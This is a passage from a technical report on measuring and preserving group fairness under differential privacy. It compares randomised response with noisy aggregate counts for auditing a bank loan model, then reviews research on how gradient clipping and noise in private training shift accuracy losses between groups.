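The banks' group statistics must include privacy noise, which the banks can add either to each applicant's reported age band or to each bank's totals. Adding noise to the age bands makes the gap look smaller than it is, by a factor that anyone who knows the noise level can calculate and correct for. Adding noise to the totals leaves the measured gap about the right size and usually gives a more precise estimate.

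### How randomised response shrinks a gap

With two groups, randomised response at a given $\varepsilon$ reports the true group with probability

$$\pi = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and the other group otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 1$, 73.1% of reports are true. Applied to the 12,000 test applicants from before, of whom 2,000 are under 30, it would on average give these figures:

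| Reported age band | Applicants | Of these, really under 30 | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and over | 7,848 | 538 | 5,346 | 68.1% |
| Under 30 | 4,152 | 1,462 | 2,674 | 64.4% |

The true approval rates are 69% and 56%, a gap of 13 points. In the noisy reports the gap is only 3.7 points, so a bank that didn't correct for the noise would conclude that its model was within tolerance.

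Most of the damage comes from the 2,690 older applicants whom the noise moved into the younger group, where they outnumber the people who belong there. Write $p$ for the true share of the smaller group and $q = \pi p + (1-\pi)(1-p)$ for the share reported as belonging to it. Of the people reported in the smaller group, a fraction $\pi p / q$ really belong. Of those reported in the larger group, a fraction $(1-\pi)p/(1-q)$ belong to the smaller one. Each reported approval rate is a mixture of the two true rates in these proportions, so the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two fractions:

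$$\frac{\text{observed gap}}{\text{true gap}} = \frac{\pi p}{q} - \frac{(1-\pi)p}{1-q} = (2\pi - 1)\,\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

For two equal groups, the last factor is 1, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ a true gap of 0.20 appears as about 0.092. If the smaller group is 10% of the population, 77% of the people reported as its members actually belong to the other group, and the same gap appears as about 0.039.

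*Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025) proves that randomised response never widens the largest gap between groups, for any number of groups. The proof covers gaps in recorded outcomes, but the same algebra applies to a model's predictions if the model doesn't see the randomised report. Uncorrected measurements therefore make the model look fairer than it is, on average.

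### Correcting the gap

Since the banks know $\pi$, they can work backwards. If $n$ of $N$ applicants are under 30, the expected number of reports of "under 30" is $\pi n + (1-\pi)(N-n)$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\text{reports} - (1-\pi)N}{2\pi - 1}$$

In the table, this is $(4{,}152 - 3{,}227)/0.462$, or about 2,000. The same calculation on the 8,020 approved applicants gives about 1,120 approvals among the under-30s, and dividing by 2,000 recovers the 56%. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, extend this to any number of groups by writing the reported rates as a matrix times the true rates and inverting the matrix. For equalised odds, they do this separately for each outcome. They also have to estimate the true group sizes from the reports, because the matrix entries depend on them.

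The correction magnifies chance variation along with the gap. With a 10% minority at $\varepsilon = 1$, it multiplies the observed gap by about 5.2 and the sampling variance by about 27. That compares the corrected gap with the uncorrected one, which was precise but wrong. Against a measurement using true group labels, the variance is about 11 times as large, or 4.7 times for equal groups. (These figures assume similar approval rates in both groups.)

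For the banks' test applicants, the 95% margin on the 13-point gap grows from 2.4 points to 6.4. The interval of roughly 7 to 19 points still shows that the model breaches the tolerance. Restoring the original precision would take about 88,000 test applicants instead of 12,000. Showing that a model is fair would be harder, because with a margin of about 6 points, even a measured gap of zero would not establish that the true gap is below 5.

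In small samples, the correction can also give impossible answers. *Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response* (2026) describes direct inversion as unbiased but liable to return an invalid distribution. Suppose 10 of a bank's 40 test applicants report being under 30, but the noise would produce about 11 such reports even if none of them were. The corrected number of applicants under 30 is minus 1.6. The bank could replace that with zero, but if every small client did this with negative estimates, the pooled total would be biased upwards. It's better to add up the uncorrected reports from all clients and then correct the total.

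### Does strong privacy make bias undetectable?

Sun and colleagues, whose clients randomise sensitive attributes during training, give a formula for the point at which privacy covers up discrimination. For $|A|$ groups, a true gap $\Delta$ and a tolerance $\tau$, they state that a system cannot reliably detect a violation if

$$\varepsilon < \ln\left(\frac{|A| - 1}{\Delta/\tau - 1}\right)$$

They assume this without proving it. It comes from supposing that randomised response shrinks the gap from $\Delta$ to $\pi\Delta$, where $\pi$ is the probability of a truthful report, and finding when $\pi\Delta$ drops below $\tau$. But false reports dilute each group's own rate and also mix in the other group's rate, which brings the two observed rates closer together. Sun and colleagues' own equation for the observed rates includes this mixing, and for two groups it gives a gap of $(2\pi - 1)\Delta$.

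The difference matters. Take two equal groups, a true gap of 0.20 and a tolerance of 0.10. The inequality gives a threshold of $\ln 1 = 0$, so no positive $\varepsilon$ would hide the violation. Their mixing equation gives

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1} \times 0.20 = 0.10, \quad \text{so} \quad \varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, for example, the observed gap is only 0.049, about half the tolerance, yet it counts as detectable under the inequality. The mixing equation also leaves out group sizes, so it holds only for groups of equal size. With a 10% minority, the threshold rises to about 2.24.

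Even a correct threshold of this kind applies only to someone who compares the raw gap with the original tolerance. An auditor who knows $\pi$ can correct the gap, or shrink the tolerance to match (from 0.10 to 0.046 for equal groups at $\varepsilon = 1$). The auditor then needs a large enough sample to detect the violation. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, two equal groups need about 400 times as many people as they would with true labels. A phone company may have that many customers, but ten banks may not. Sun and colleagues' weaker claim, that privacy noise reduces the statistical power to detect bias, is correct.

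### Adding noise to group counts instead

A bank already knows its customers' ages, so it can compute exact counts by age and then add noise to them. For example, it might sort its test applicants into four cells by age band (two bands) and whether the model approved them. Replacing one applicant's record can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, so the four counts together have an L2 sensitivity of $\sqrt{2}$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the parameter $\rho$ of zero-concentrated differential privacy can be at most 0.0175. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 7.6 to each count meets this limit.

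The server adds up the cells across the ten banks. If every bank adds the full noise, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about 24. This shifts the approval rate by about 0.2 percentage points for the 10,000 older applicants and about 0.9 points for the 2,000 younger ones. Both shifts are smaller than the sampling error in the gap, which has a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

The table compares this with randomised response at the same $\varepsilon$. The last column is for one bank with 240 test applicants, 40 of them under 30, and gives the standard deviation of the error in their approval rate. Both columns include sampling error.

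| Method | 95% margin on the global gap | Error for 40 younger applicants at one bank |
|---|---|---|
| True counts, no privacy noise | 2.4 points | 8 points |
| Noisy counts, banks share the noise under secure aggregation | 2.4 points | not released |
| Noisy counts, each bank adds the full noise | 2.9 points | 16 points |
| Randomised response, corrected | 6.4 points | 20 points |

Noisy counts estimate the global gap much more accurately than randomised response because their noise doesn't grow with the number of people. In a group twice as large, the same noise has half the effect on the rate. With randomised response, each additional person adds noise, so the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. At a single small bank, both methods are too noisy to distinguish a gap of 13 points from no gap.

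*Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) relies on the same property in a setting with one data holder. Replacing one of $N$ records changes a group's share of the data by at most $1/N$, so adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to that share uses $1/(2N^2\sigma^2)$ of the privacy budget. The paper's private classifier provably approaches its demographic parity target at a rate of $\log(N)/\sqrt{N}$, which matches the best non-private methods except for the logarithm.

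For several sites, Xue and Yu have each site $s$ release its group shares with Gaussian noise of standard deviation

$$\sigma_s = \frac{4\sqrt{2\ln(5/\delta_s)}}{n_s\,\varepsilon_s}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of records that the site uses for this step. At $\varepsilon_s = 1$ and $\delta_s = 10^{-6}$, that is about 22 people, roughly three times the noise in the example above. The formula is the textbook one for a release that gets a quarter of the site's budget, which leaves room for the other statistics their method needs.

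Xue and Yu estimate the overall gap as a weighted average of the gaps at each site. This is valid under their assumption that every site's records come from the same population, but it fails when customers differ as much as those of North Bank and South Bank. The ten banks should pool noisy counts instead.

### What each kind of noise protects

An $\varepsilon$ of 1 protects different things in the two cases. Randomised response hides Ana's age band from everyone who sees the report, including whoever collects it. But to calculate approval rates, somebody must link the report to the model's decision about her, and nothing hides that decision or the rest of her file. Noisy counts hide her whole record from anyone who sees only the totals, but the bank must know her true age and add the noise honestly.

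Noisy counts are the better choice for the ten banks. Ana's bank already has her date of birth, so hiding her age band from it would achieve little. Randomised response is more useful where nobody holds the attribute yet, for instance if the banks surveyed applicants about their ethnicity and wanted each applicant to be able to deny the recorded answer. Phones can use either method. If every phone adds a small share of the noise and secure aggregation combines the results, the total can approach the accuracy of noisy counts without users having to trust the server.

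### Measuring the gap every round

All these margins are for a single measurement. A method that adjusts a fairness penalty during training may need to measure the gap in every round, which uses much more of the privacy budget.

Suppose Ana's age band goes through randomised response again each round, with fresh noise at $\varepsilon = 1$. A single report is true 73% of the time. Someone who takes the majority of five reports is right 88% of the time, rising to 99.3% with 25 reports. After 100 rounds, they would be wrong less than once in 100,000 tries. The total $\varepsilon$ is then 100, which is too large to give a useful privacy guarantee.

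Sun and colleagues' algorithm redraws the noisy attribute every time a record enters a mini-batch, and each draw uses the full $\varepsilon$. Over five rounds with one pass over the data each, the total privacy loss can therefore reach $5\varepsilon$. The server receives only the models trained on those draws, which probably reveal less than the draws themselves, but a privacy guarantee has to cover every draw.

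One remedy is to count every measurement against a fixed total privacy budget. If 100 randomised reports about Ana must stay within a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 (with $\delta = 10^{-6}$), each can have an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.019 and is true 50.5% of the time. For noisy counts, spreading the same budget over 100 rounds makes the noise in each round ten times as large. The error in the younger group's approval rate is then 8.5 percentage points per round if each bank adds the full noise, or 2.7 if the banks share it.

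The number of younger applicants in the data does not change during training, so the banks only have to release it once. Measuring only every tenth round reduces the noise in each measurement by a factor of about 3.2. If the gap changes slowly, the server can average recent measurements without using more of the privacy budget. How much of the budget should go to measurement depends on how much training needs.

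The other remedy is to randomise Ana's age band once and reuse the report, which keeps the total privacy loss for her age band at an $\varepsilon$ of 1 however many rounds follow. However, the errors no longer average out across rounds. If chance makes the gap look 3 points too small in the first round, it will probably look too small in later rounds as well, and a fairness penalty that trains against the same reports could end up fitting their noise. This method also protects only the age band. If a bank recalculates approvals by reported age band every round and sends exact counts, those counts still depend on the rest of Ana's record. Protecting the whole record requires noise on the counts too, which uses additional privacy budget.

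Xue and Yu address a related problem: searching for the right approval threshold requires the group gap at hundreds of candidate thresholds. They sort the applicants' scores into narrow intervals and build a binary tree over them, in which each node counts the applicants in the intervals below it. Each site releases noisy counts for the whole tree once. With 1,024 intervals, each applicant affects only about ten counts, one at each level. The number of applicants above any threshold is also the sum of at most about ten counts, so the server can try every threshold without another query. A separate noisy query for each threshold would count as 1,024 releases against the privacy budget. Noise can make the estimated gap rise where the true gap would fall, so a further step smooths the estimates without accessing the data again.

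### Training a fair model on randomised attributes

Mozannar and colleagues ask whether a learner that has seen only randomised group labels can train a fair model. They show that if a model does not use the randomised label as an input, it treats the true groups exactly alike if and only if it treats the reported groups exactly alike. This holds for demographic parity, equalised odds and several other criteria. The equivalence doesn't extend to approximate fairness, because a small gap between the reported groups can mean a large one between the true groups.

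A model that uses the randomised label can look perfectly fair across the reported groups and still be extremely unfair across the true ones. Mozannar and colleagues construct such a model, which can also infer the true group from other features. For a 10% minority at $\varepsilon = 1$, it approves half the people in each reported group but no true members of the minority. It equalises the rates by approving majority members more often when the noise has put them in the minority group.

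The training method has two steps, each using half of the data. In the first step, a learner minimises errors while an auditor penalises gaps in equalised odds between the reported groups. The resulting model doesn't take the group labels as input. Its error bound does not depend on $\varepsilon$, but the bound on its group gap gets worse with stronger privacy and with more complex models.

The second step adjusts the decisions to close the remaining gap. It assigns a probability of approval to each combination of the first model's prediction and the reported group. To choose these probabilities, it uses the correction described above to estimate the first model's true positive and false positive rates for the true groups. It can then calculate how any choice would affect the true groups, because the probability of each reported group given the true group is known. A linear program finds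 the choice with the fewest errors that keeps the estimated gap within a set limit. The bound on the final gap no longer depends on the model's complexity, but privacy now worsens the error bound as well.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on US census data from 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict income, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Averaged over ten random splits, the two-step model had a smaller group gap than the first step alone at every privacy level they tried. It was also less accurate, particularly at small $\varepsilon$. They used one dataset with two large groups and trained the model centrally, so the results don't show how well the method would work with ten clients whose populations differ.

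Their theoretical guarantee for the corrected gap helps little in choosing a sample size. For the banks' 12,000 test applicants at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 95% confidence, it limits the error only to about 35, but the gap itself cannot exceed 1. The bound is so loose because it divides by the square of the share of applicants in the smallest combination of group and outcome, here the 6.7% who are younger defaulters. The approximate variances above are more useful for this purpose.

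Ghoukasian and Asoodeh later replaced the randomised response in this framework with a mechanism that reports group membership truthfully with a different probability for each group. On law school data, accuracy was similar and the equalised odds gap was smaller at most privacy levels. On census data, the gap was smaller at larger $\varepsilon$, but at smaller $\varepsilon$ their version was more accurate and less fair. They designed the mechanism to minimise the gap in the reported data and so prepare fairer training data, which is the wrong goal for an auditor trying to measure the true gap. With a 10% minority at $\varepsilon = 1$, a true gap of 0.20 would appear as 0.023 under their mechanism, compared with 0.039 under randomised response, and correcting it would take about two and a half times as many people.

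### Private bias measurement at LinkedIn

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn measures racial bias in its ranking systems under privacy protection. Only about 6% of its US members have reported their race or ethnicity, and they are not a random sample. Mozannar and colleagues show that data from such volunteers is enough if, among people with the same group and outcome, the decision to report is unrelated to the model's prediction. LinkedIn tried to adjust statistically for who volunteers, but this gave the right direction of bias without a reliable size. The company therefore uses surname, location and census tables to estimate the probability that each of the other members belongs to each of six groups.

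One team holds these probabilities and another holds the ranking results. They match the two tables by encrypted member identifiers and calculate group averages on encrypted values, so only the averages become readable. Beforehand, randomised response with $\varepsilon = 4.5$ changes 5.26% of the volunteers' answers. Osoba and colleagues concede that this $\varepsilon$ is high for a standalone guarantee and regard it as one layer of protection alongside encryption, deletion and minimum group sizes.

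Even this few changes can matter for a small group. If 1% of the volunteers belonged to one of the six groups, fewer than half of the randomised answers naming that group would come from its members.

LinkedIn also decided against storing a single randomised table for reuse, because it did not want a lasting record linking members to race labels, especially deliberately false ones. Every run therefore needs fresh noise. Ten runs allow a total $\varepsilon$ of up to 45 for a volunteer, so across repeated runs the protection comes mainly from nobody seeing the individual answers. Meta's system for measuring fairness in ad delivery adds noise to the aggregated results instead. Osoba and colleagues consider noise on the inputs the stronger guarantee, since it protects people before anyone combines their data. It is stronger at equal $\varepsilon$, but an $\varepsilon$ of 4.5 on the inputs could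 easily protect people less than a smaller $\varepsilon$ on the totals.

LinkedIn found no statistically significant differences between groups in the two ranking systems that Osoba and colleagues report on. Its test flags a system only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. This is lenient, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant. Adding noise also makes a system more likely to pass, because it widens the intervals. The ten banks should instead accept a model only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance.

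## How clipping and noise shift errors between groups

Clipping and noise during training can change the gap between groups because they alter what the model learns, often more for one group than for another. Noise in a measurement of the gap affects only what the banks know about it.

Clipping applies the same bound to every record's gradient, so it shrinks the largest gradients most. Loans that the model predicts badly have larger gradients than those it predicts well. A model trained mostly on older borrowers will usually make larger errors on younger ones, so clipping tends to shrink younger borrowers' gradients more. This reduces their influence on the update, although their predictions most need correcting.

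### How clipping can reverse an update

Suppose the loan model has only two parameters, the weights it gives to income and to length of credit history. A batch contains 90 older borrowers and 10 younger ones. Each older borrower's gradient is (−0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so raising both weights would reduce the errors for older borrowers. Each younger borrower's gradient is (0, 8). The model scores them too low because of their short histories, and lowering the credit-history weight would quickly reduce their errors.

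With a clipping bound of 1, the older borrowers' gradients stay as they are and the younger borrowers' shrink to (0, 1). The last two columns give the effect of one small step on each borrower's loss, in multiples of the learning rate:

| | Average gradient | Older borrower's loss | Younger borrower's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | (−0.72, 0.26) | falls by 0.42 | falls by 2.08 |
| Clipping bound of 1 | (−0.72, −0.44) | falls by 0.84 | rises by 3.52 |

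Without clipping, the step helps both groups, but clipping doubles its benefit to older borrowers and makes the predictions for younger ones worse. Clipping turns the update by 51 degrees and hardly changes its length (from 0.77 to 0.84), so a different learning rate would not correct the change in direction.

Noise then makes weak signals harder to learn from. The noise has the same standard deviation for every group, but a group's clipped gradients can add up to at most the clipping bound times the number of its members in the batch. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 times the bound in any one direction, a group with 28 members in the batch can produce a signal up to 35 times that standard deviation, while a group with two members can produce one at most 2.5 times as large.

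Noise is less of a problem for the ten banks, because each round's sum in their example covers all 100,000 loans. If a sixth of those loans went to people under 30, as in the test data, the clipped gradients of younger borrowers could add up to almost 17,000, compared with noise of 22. Clipping is probably a greater risk than noise for these banks.

### Unequal accuracy loss in trained models

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) drew attention to the problem with a test on handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit, so a batch of 256 held only two or three 8s. They trained a small neural network with DP-SGD, the standard recipe of clipping and Gaussian noise, at an $\varepsilon$ of 6.23.

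Without privacy, the network recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%, as did noise alone. Together they reduced it to 77%, while accuracy on the 2s fell only to 98%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that unclipped gradients for the 8s are long enough to overcome the noise, and that clipped gradients without noise can still adjust parts of the network that other digits don't use. With both clipping and noise, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 170 early on and was still 110 after 60 passes through the data. The network kept misclassifying 8s, but their clipped gradients were too short to stand out from the noise.

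At every noise level tested, the private network was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on the 8s than on the 2s, compared with under 3 points without privacy. Longer training used more of the privacy budget without closing this gap. Larger batches narrowed it but also raised $\varepsilon$.

They found the same pattern with people. When they trained a network to classify gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones, differentially private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. In a test with 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, private models classified the sentiment of the standard English tweets almost perfectly but did much worse on the African-American English ones. In a model that estimates age, privacy tended to reduce accuracy most for the combinations of age, gender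 and skin colour, out of 72, that the ordinary model already predicted worst.

Their federated experiment had a less clear result. The clients were 80,000 Reddit users, and the model predicted the next word in a post. In each round, 100 users trained the model on their own posts, and the procedure clipped each user's whole update and added noise to the sum. The private models reached overall accuracy of just over 18%, close to the ordinary model's 18.3%, but $\varepsilon$ was above the target limit of 10 in the other experiments.

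Users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words got worse predictions from the private model than from the non-private one. Predictions were about as good for users with the largest vocabularies and much better for those with the smallest. The private model favoured very common words, which suits people who use few others. Many users with tiny vocabularies also wrote mostly in emojis, which the experiment had replaced with a single, easily predicted symbol.

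The explanation for the losses also applies to other federations that clip whole updates. A user who writes like everyone else sends a short update that points the same way as other people's, so most of it remains after clipping and noise, whereas an unusual user sends a long update and loses most of it. However, the experiment looked at differences in vocabulary and did not measure a gap between demographic groups.

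### Wrong direction or wrong length

Clipping can change both the length and the direction of the average gradient. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, tested which change does more harm. They again made the digit 8 rare and trained two networks without noise. One took steps in the original direction but with the length that clipping would have produced, and the other took steps of the original length but in the clipped direction.

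| Error in each step | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Wrong direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

An error in the length of the average gradient changes how fast the model moves towards the same solution. An error in its direction builds up over training as long as clipping keeps cutting the same group's gradients. Random noise tends to average out because its direction varies from step to step. Esipova and colleagues therefore conclude that gradient misalignment, a change in the average gradient's direction, is the main cause of unequal accuracy loss. They do not separate the effects of length and direction perfectly, since the amount of loss they attribute to direction depends on which error they remove first.

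A shortage of data cannot be the only reason that disadvantaged groups lose more accuracy, although it is the explanation Chen and colleagues give. Esipova and colleagues drew about 14,000 men and 14,000 women from US census data and predicted whether each earned over $50,000. Private training reduced accuracy by 10.6 percentage points for men and 3.6 for women. On Dutch census data, where the groups were again equal in size, men lost 3.8 points and women 0.4. In both cases, the ordinary model was less accurate for men. Group size alone did not explain accuracy in the 2019 experiments either, since a private model that classified wildlife photographs did well on reptiles even though they were relatively rare.

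Esipova and colleagues also cite work by Jaiswal and Mower Provost in which over-represented groups were harmed more. A designer therefore can't tell from group sizes alone which group will be harmed more. The ten banks would learn more by using noisy counts to compare how often each age band's gradients exceed the clipping bound.

### A limit on how far privacy can change a gap

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022) prove in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* that, with enough data and a suitable model, differential privacy changes group fairness only slightly. Their proof covers demographic parity with two outcomes, equalised odds and similar criteria.

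The first step is to show that two models $h$ and $h'$ with similar parameters make the same decision for any applicant whose margin is wide enough. The margin is the difference between a model's scores for the two possible decisions. In a linear model, replacing $h$ with $h'$ changes the margin by at most $2\|x\|\,\|h - h'\|$, where $x$ is the applicant's feature vector.

Suppose private training moves the banks' parameters by 0.01 and no applicant's features have a length above 1. Only applicants with a margin of 0.02 or less can then get a different decision. If that is 3% of younger applicants and 1% of older ones, the gap in approval rates can change by at most 4 percentage points. Mangold and colleagues state this more generally as

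$$|F_k(h) - F_k(h')| \le \chi_k(h)\,\|h - h'\|$$

where $F_k$ measures how far the model favours or disadvantages group $k$, and $\chi_k(h)$ is large if many people have narrow margins.

The second step bounds the distance between the private model and the best non-private one. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, this distance is at most proportional to $\sqrt{p}/n$ for $p$ parameters and $n$ training records. Training on all 100,000 loans instead of the smallest bank's 2,000 therefore tightens the bound by a factor of about 50, while quadrupling the number of parameters only doubles it. The bound also implies that the unknown non-private model cannot be much fairer than the private one. Both models can still be unfair, since a model with a gap of 13 points before privacy would still have a gap of about 13 points after it.

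The second step requires a strongly convex training objective, which has a single minimum and curves upwards around it in every direction. Logistic regression meets this requirement with a standard penalty on large weights, but neural networks generally do not, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the losses that Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in neural networks. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that every small model is safe from such losses. Men still lost 3.8 points in a logistic regression with 120 parameters that Esipova and colleagues trained on about 48,000 records of Dutch data.

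This is another reason for the ten banks to use logistic regression, which also seemed less exposed to the known reconstruction attacks. It is also a reason to split the noise between them under secure aggregation. If every bank adds the full noise, the total noise is about 3.2 times as large, and the bound presumably loosens by a similar factor.

### When a gap narrows because everyone does worse

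Heavy noise can also make a gap between groups disappear. Suppose the noisy loan model approves a random 65% of applicants in each age band. Demographic parity and equalised odds then both hold exactly. But the share of good payers who get a loan falls from 90% to 65% among older applicants and from 80% to 65% among younger ones, and the banks lend to 65% of defaulters instead of 20%.

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) reports a similar result for a model trained to detect fraudulent bank account applications at an $\varepsilon$ of 1. Ordinary private training produced a model that labelled almost every application honest. It must therefore have flagged almost the same share of people under and over 50, but it was useless for detecting fraud. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of age group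 and fraud status was 0.9%.

The banks should therefore report each group's error rates alongside the gap, with the rates of a non-private model for comparison. A narrower gap is an improvement only if the worse-off group gets better predictions than before. The gap can also narrow when both groups' error rates rise, if the better-off group's rates rise more.

### Clipping without turning the update

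Shrinking every gradient by the same factor prevents misalignment. In the two-parameter example, dividing all the gradients by 8 brings the longest down to the bound of 1 and gives an average of (−0.09, 0.0325). This average points in the same direction as the original, so both groups benefit again. But the update is only an eighth as long, while the noise stays the same.

Esipova and colleagues took this idea, called global scaling, from earlier work on speeding up private training. The designer chooses an upper limit $Z$ on gradient length, and the method multiplies every gradient by $C/Z$. The original version discarded any gradient longer than $Z$. Esipova and colleagues clip it to $C$ instead, because discarding it would again mostly affect under-represented groups. They also adjust $Z$ during training, using a noisy count of the gradients near or above it. This count can be very noisy,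 so it adds negligible privacy loss.

Another way is to give each group its own clipping bound. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, raise the bound for groups whose gradients often exceed it. For group $k$,

$$C_k = C_0\left(1 + \frac{\text{share of group } k\text{'s gradients longer than } C_0}{\text{share of all gradients longer than } C_0}\right)$$

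with noise added to the counts behind these shares. In the example, all the younger borrowers' gradients exceed 1 but only a tenth of the batch's do, so the younger group's bound rises to 11. Clipping then no longer cuts any gradient, but one younger borrower can change the sum by up to 11, so the noise must be 11 times as large.

Esipova and colleagues write that the largest of the groups' clipping bounds sets the noise, but their pseudocode, based on the original code, scales the noise to $C_0$. In the example, this would make a younger borrower's privacy loss up to 121 times what the designer intended, so the line is worth checking before reusing the method.

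The table shows the accuracy of each approach in their tests, all on centralised data:

| Data and $\varepsilon$ | Group | No privacy | Ordinary private training | Group-specific bounds | Global scaling, adjusted $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5.90 | 2s | 98.0% | 89.0% | 89.5% | 92.0% |
| | 8s (rare) | 84.3% | 26.3% | 59.3% | 65.5% |
| Celebrity photos, 2.49 | No glasses | 95.8% | 86.5% | 91.8% | 94.2% |
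| | Glasses (rare) | 89.7% | 74.0% | 79.7% | 84.5% |
| US census, 3.41 | Men | 80.5% | 69.9% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| | Women | 92.2% | 88.5% | 89.4% | 92.3% |
| Dutch census, 2.27 | Men | 79.9% | 76.0% | 78.9% | 79.4% |
| | Women | 86.9% | 86.4% | 86.6% | 86.7% |

Ordinary private training lost 58 points on the rare digit, nearly three times the loss that Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured at a similar $\varepsilon$. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the network and its settings. Of the three private methods in the table, global scaling was the most accurate for every group. On the US census data, the accuracy gap between men and women was just under 12 points, the same as without privacy, and neither group did worse.

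Global scaling can at most remove the unfairness that private training adds, leaving any unfairness the model would have had without it. It needs no sensitive attributes during training, whereas group-specific clipping bounds do. Those bounds may also give groups unequal protection against real attacks, even though the formal guarantee is the same for everyone.

### Smooth clipping

Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, object that ordinary clipping gives every gradient above the bound the same length, however strong its signal was. Their method replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve:

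$$\bar{g} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{C}{\|g\|}\right) g$$

The formula also adds a tiny constant to $\|g\|$ to avoid dividing by zero. The resulting gradient's length never exceeds $C$, so the usual noise still gives the same privacy guarantee. With $C = 1$, gradients of length 1.1 and 1.2 are shortened to 0.79 and 0.82, whereas ordinary clipping would shorten both to 1. The method also adjusts $C$ during training so that a chosen share of gradients stays below it.

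Smooth clipping preserves very little of the difference between long gradients. Soleymani and colleagues use lengths of 20 and 1,000 to illustrate what ordinary clipping loses, but smooth clipping reduces these to 0.999 and 1.000. In the two-parameter example, smooth clipping at the same bound turns the average back by only 2 of the 51 degrees, and the younger borrowers' loss still rises. Smoothing alone was also not enough in Soleymani and colleagues' tests. With a fixed bound, it narrowed the gap between groups in 6 of 13 comparisons and widened it in 7.

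Tests of the full method at an $\varepsilon$ of 8 used hospital notes, intensive-care records and US census data, all centralised. They measured the difference in loss between groups, averaged over sex, age and, for the hospital notes, ethnicity. Compared with ordinary private training, the method reduced that difference by 25% to 87% in five of six settings and increased it by 12% in the sixth. Compared with ordinary clipping and an adjusted bound, it reduced the difference by 8% to 48%, but again increased it in one setting.

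The 87% reduction is relative to a model that had barely learned anything. That model, produced by ordinary private training with a very low clipping bound, reached 63% accuracy and almost never identified a high earner correctly. Relative to a model trained with the adjusted bound, the reduction in that setting was 16.5%.

Even the more typical reductions may not change many decisions. On the intensive-care data, the method reduced the difference in loss between groups by 53% and the total loss by 48%, so the groups' relative positions hardly changed. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.9%. Loss can fall when a model becomes less overconfident in its mistakes, even if it corrects none of them. Esipova and colleagues had already found that differences in loss can be misleading. On the US census data, another method they tested shrank the gap in the loss added by privacy from 0.17 to 0.05, but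 widened the corresponding gap in accuracy from 6.9 to 7.9 points.

Soleymani and colleagues also report a smaller difference in loss between men and women than Esipova and colleagues obtained with global scaling, 0.168 compared with 0.21. But Soleymani and colleagues' method produced higher losses for both women (0.364 compared with 0.18) and men (0.532 compared with 0.39). The two studies weighted errors differently, so the comparison is weak evidence for either method.

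### Sampling the worst-off group more often

The methods so far try to restore what privacy took away. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues aim instead for the highest possible accuracy in the worst-off group, so making the other groups worse does not count as progress. Their training objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{v} \sum_g v_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and the group weights $v_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The largest weighted sum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the model has to improve for that group.

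Clipping can undo such weights when they are applied in the obvious way, by multiplying each person's gradient by their group's weight before clipping. For example, multiplying a younger borrower's gradient of 8 by 5 gives 40, which clipping cuts to 1, just as it would without the weight. Weighting also makes the updates erratic, because it relies on the few younger borrowers who happen to be in the batch.

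Their method, called ASC, changes who is in the batch:

1. It draws a share $v_g$ of each batch from group $g$.
2. It sets a clipping bound for each group so that the step has the same privacy cost for everyone. People in a heavily sampled group take part more often, so their bound is lower.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients from all groups and adds noise once to the total.
4. Every so often, it measures each group's loss with noise and increases the weights of groups with high losses.

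The lower clipping bound limits what sampling can achieve. Over many steps, the bound is roughly inversely proportional to the sampling rate, so the largest total contribution a group can make depends only on its size. In the two-parameter example, the clipped gradients of the 10 younger borrowers add up to (0, 10). If younger borrowers make up half of the batch, 50 of them each have a bound of 0.2, and their total is still (0, 10), while the older borrowers' total falls from (−72, −54) to (−40, −30).

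The update lowers the weight on credit history, as the younger borrowers need, only when they make up more than about 83% of the batch. At that point, the update is less than a sixth as long as the original clipped update, but the noise has not changed. Extra sampling helps groups more when their gradients are short enough that they are not clipped. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues acknowledge that other groups can still overwhelm a very small one.

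In their tests at an $\varepsilon$ of 1, again on centralised data, the gains were large. Each cell gives the accuracy for the worst group, followed by the average over groups:

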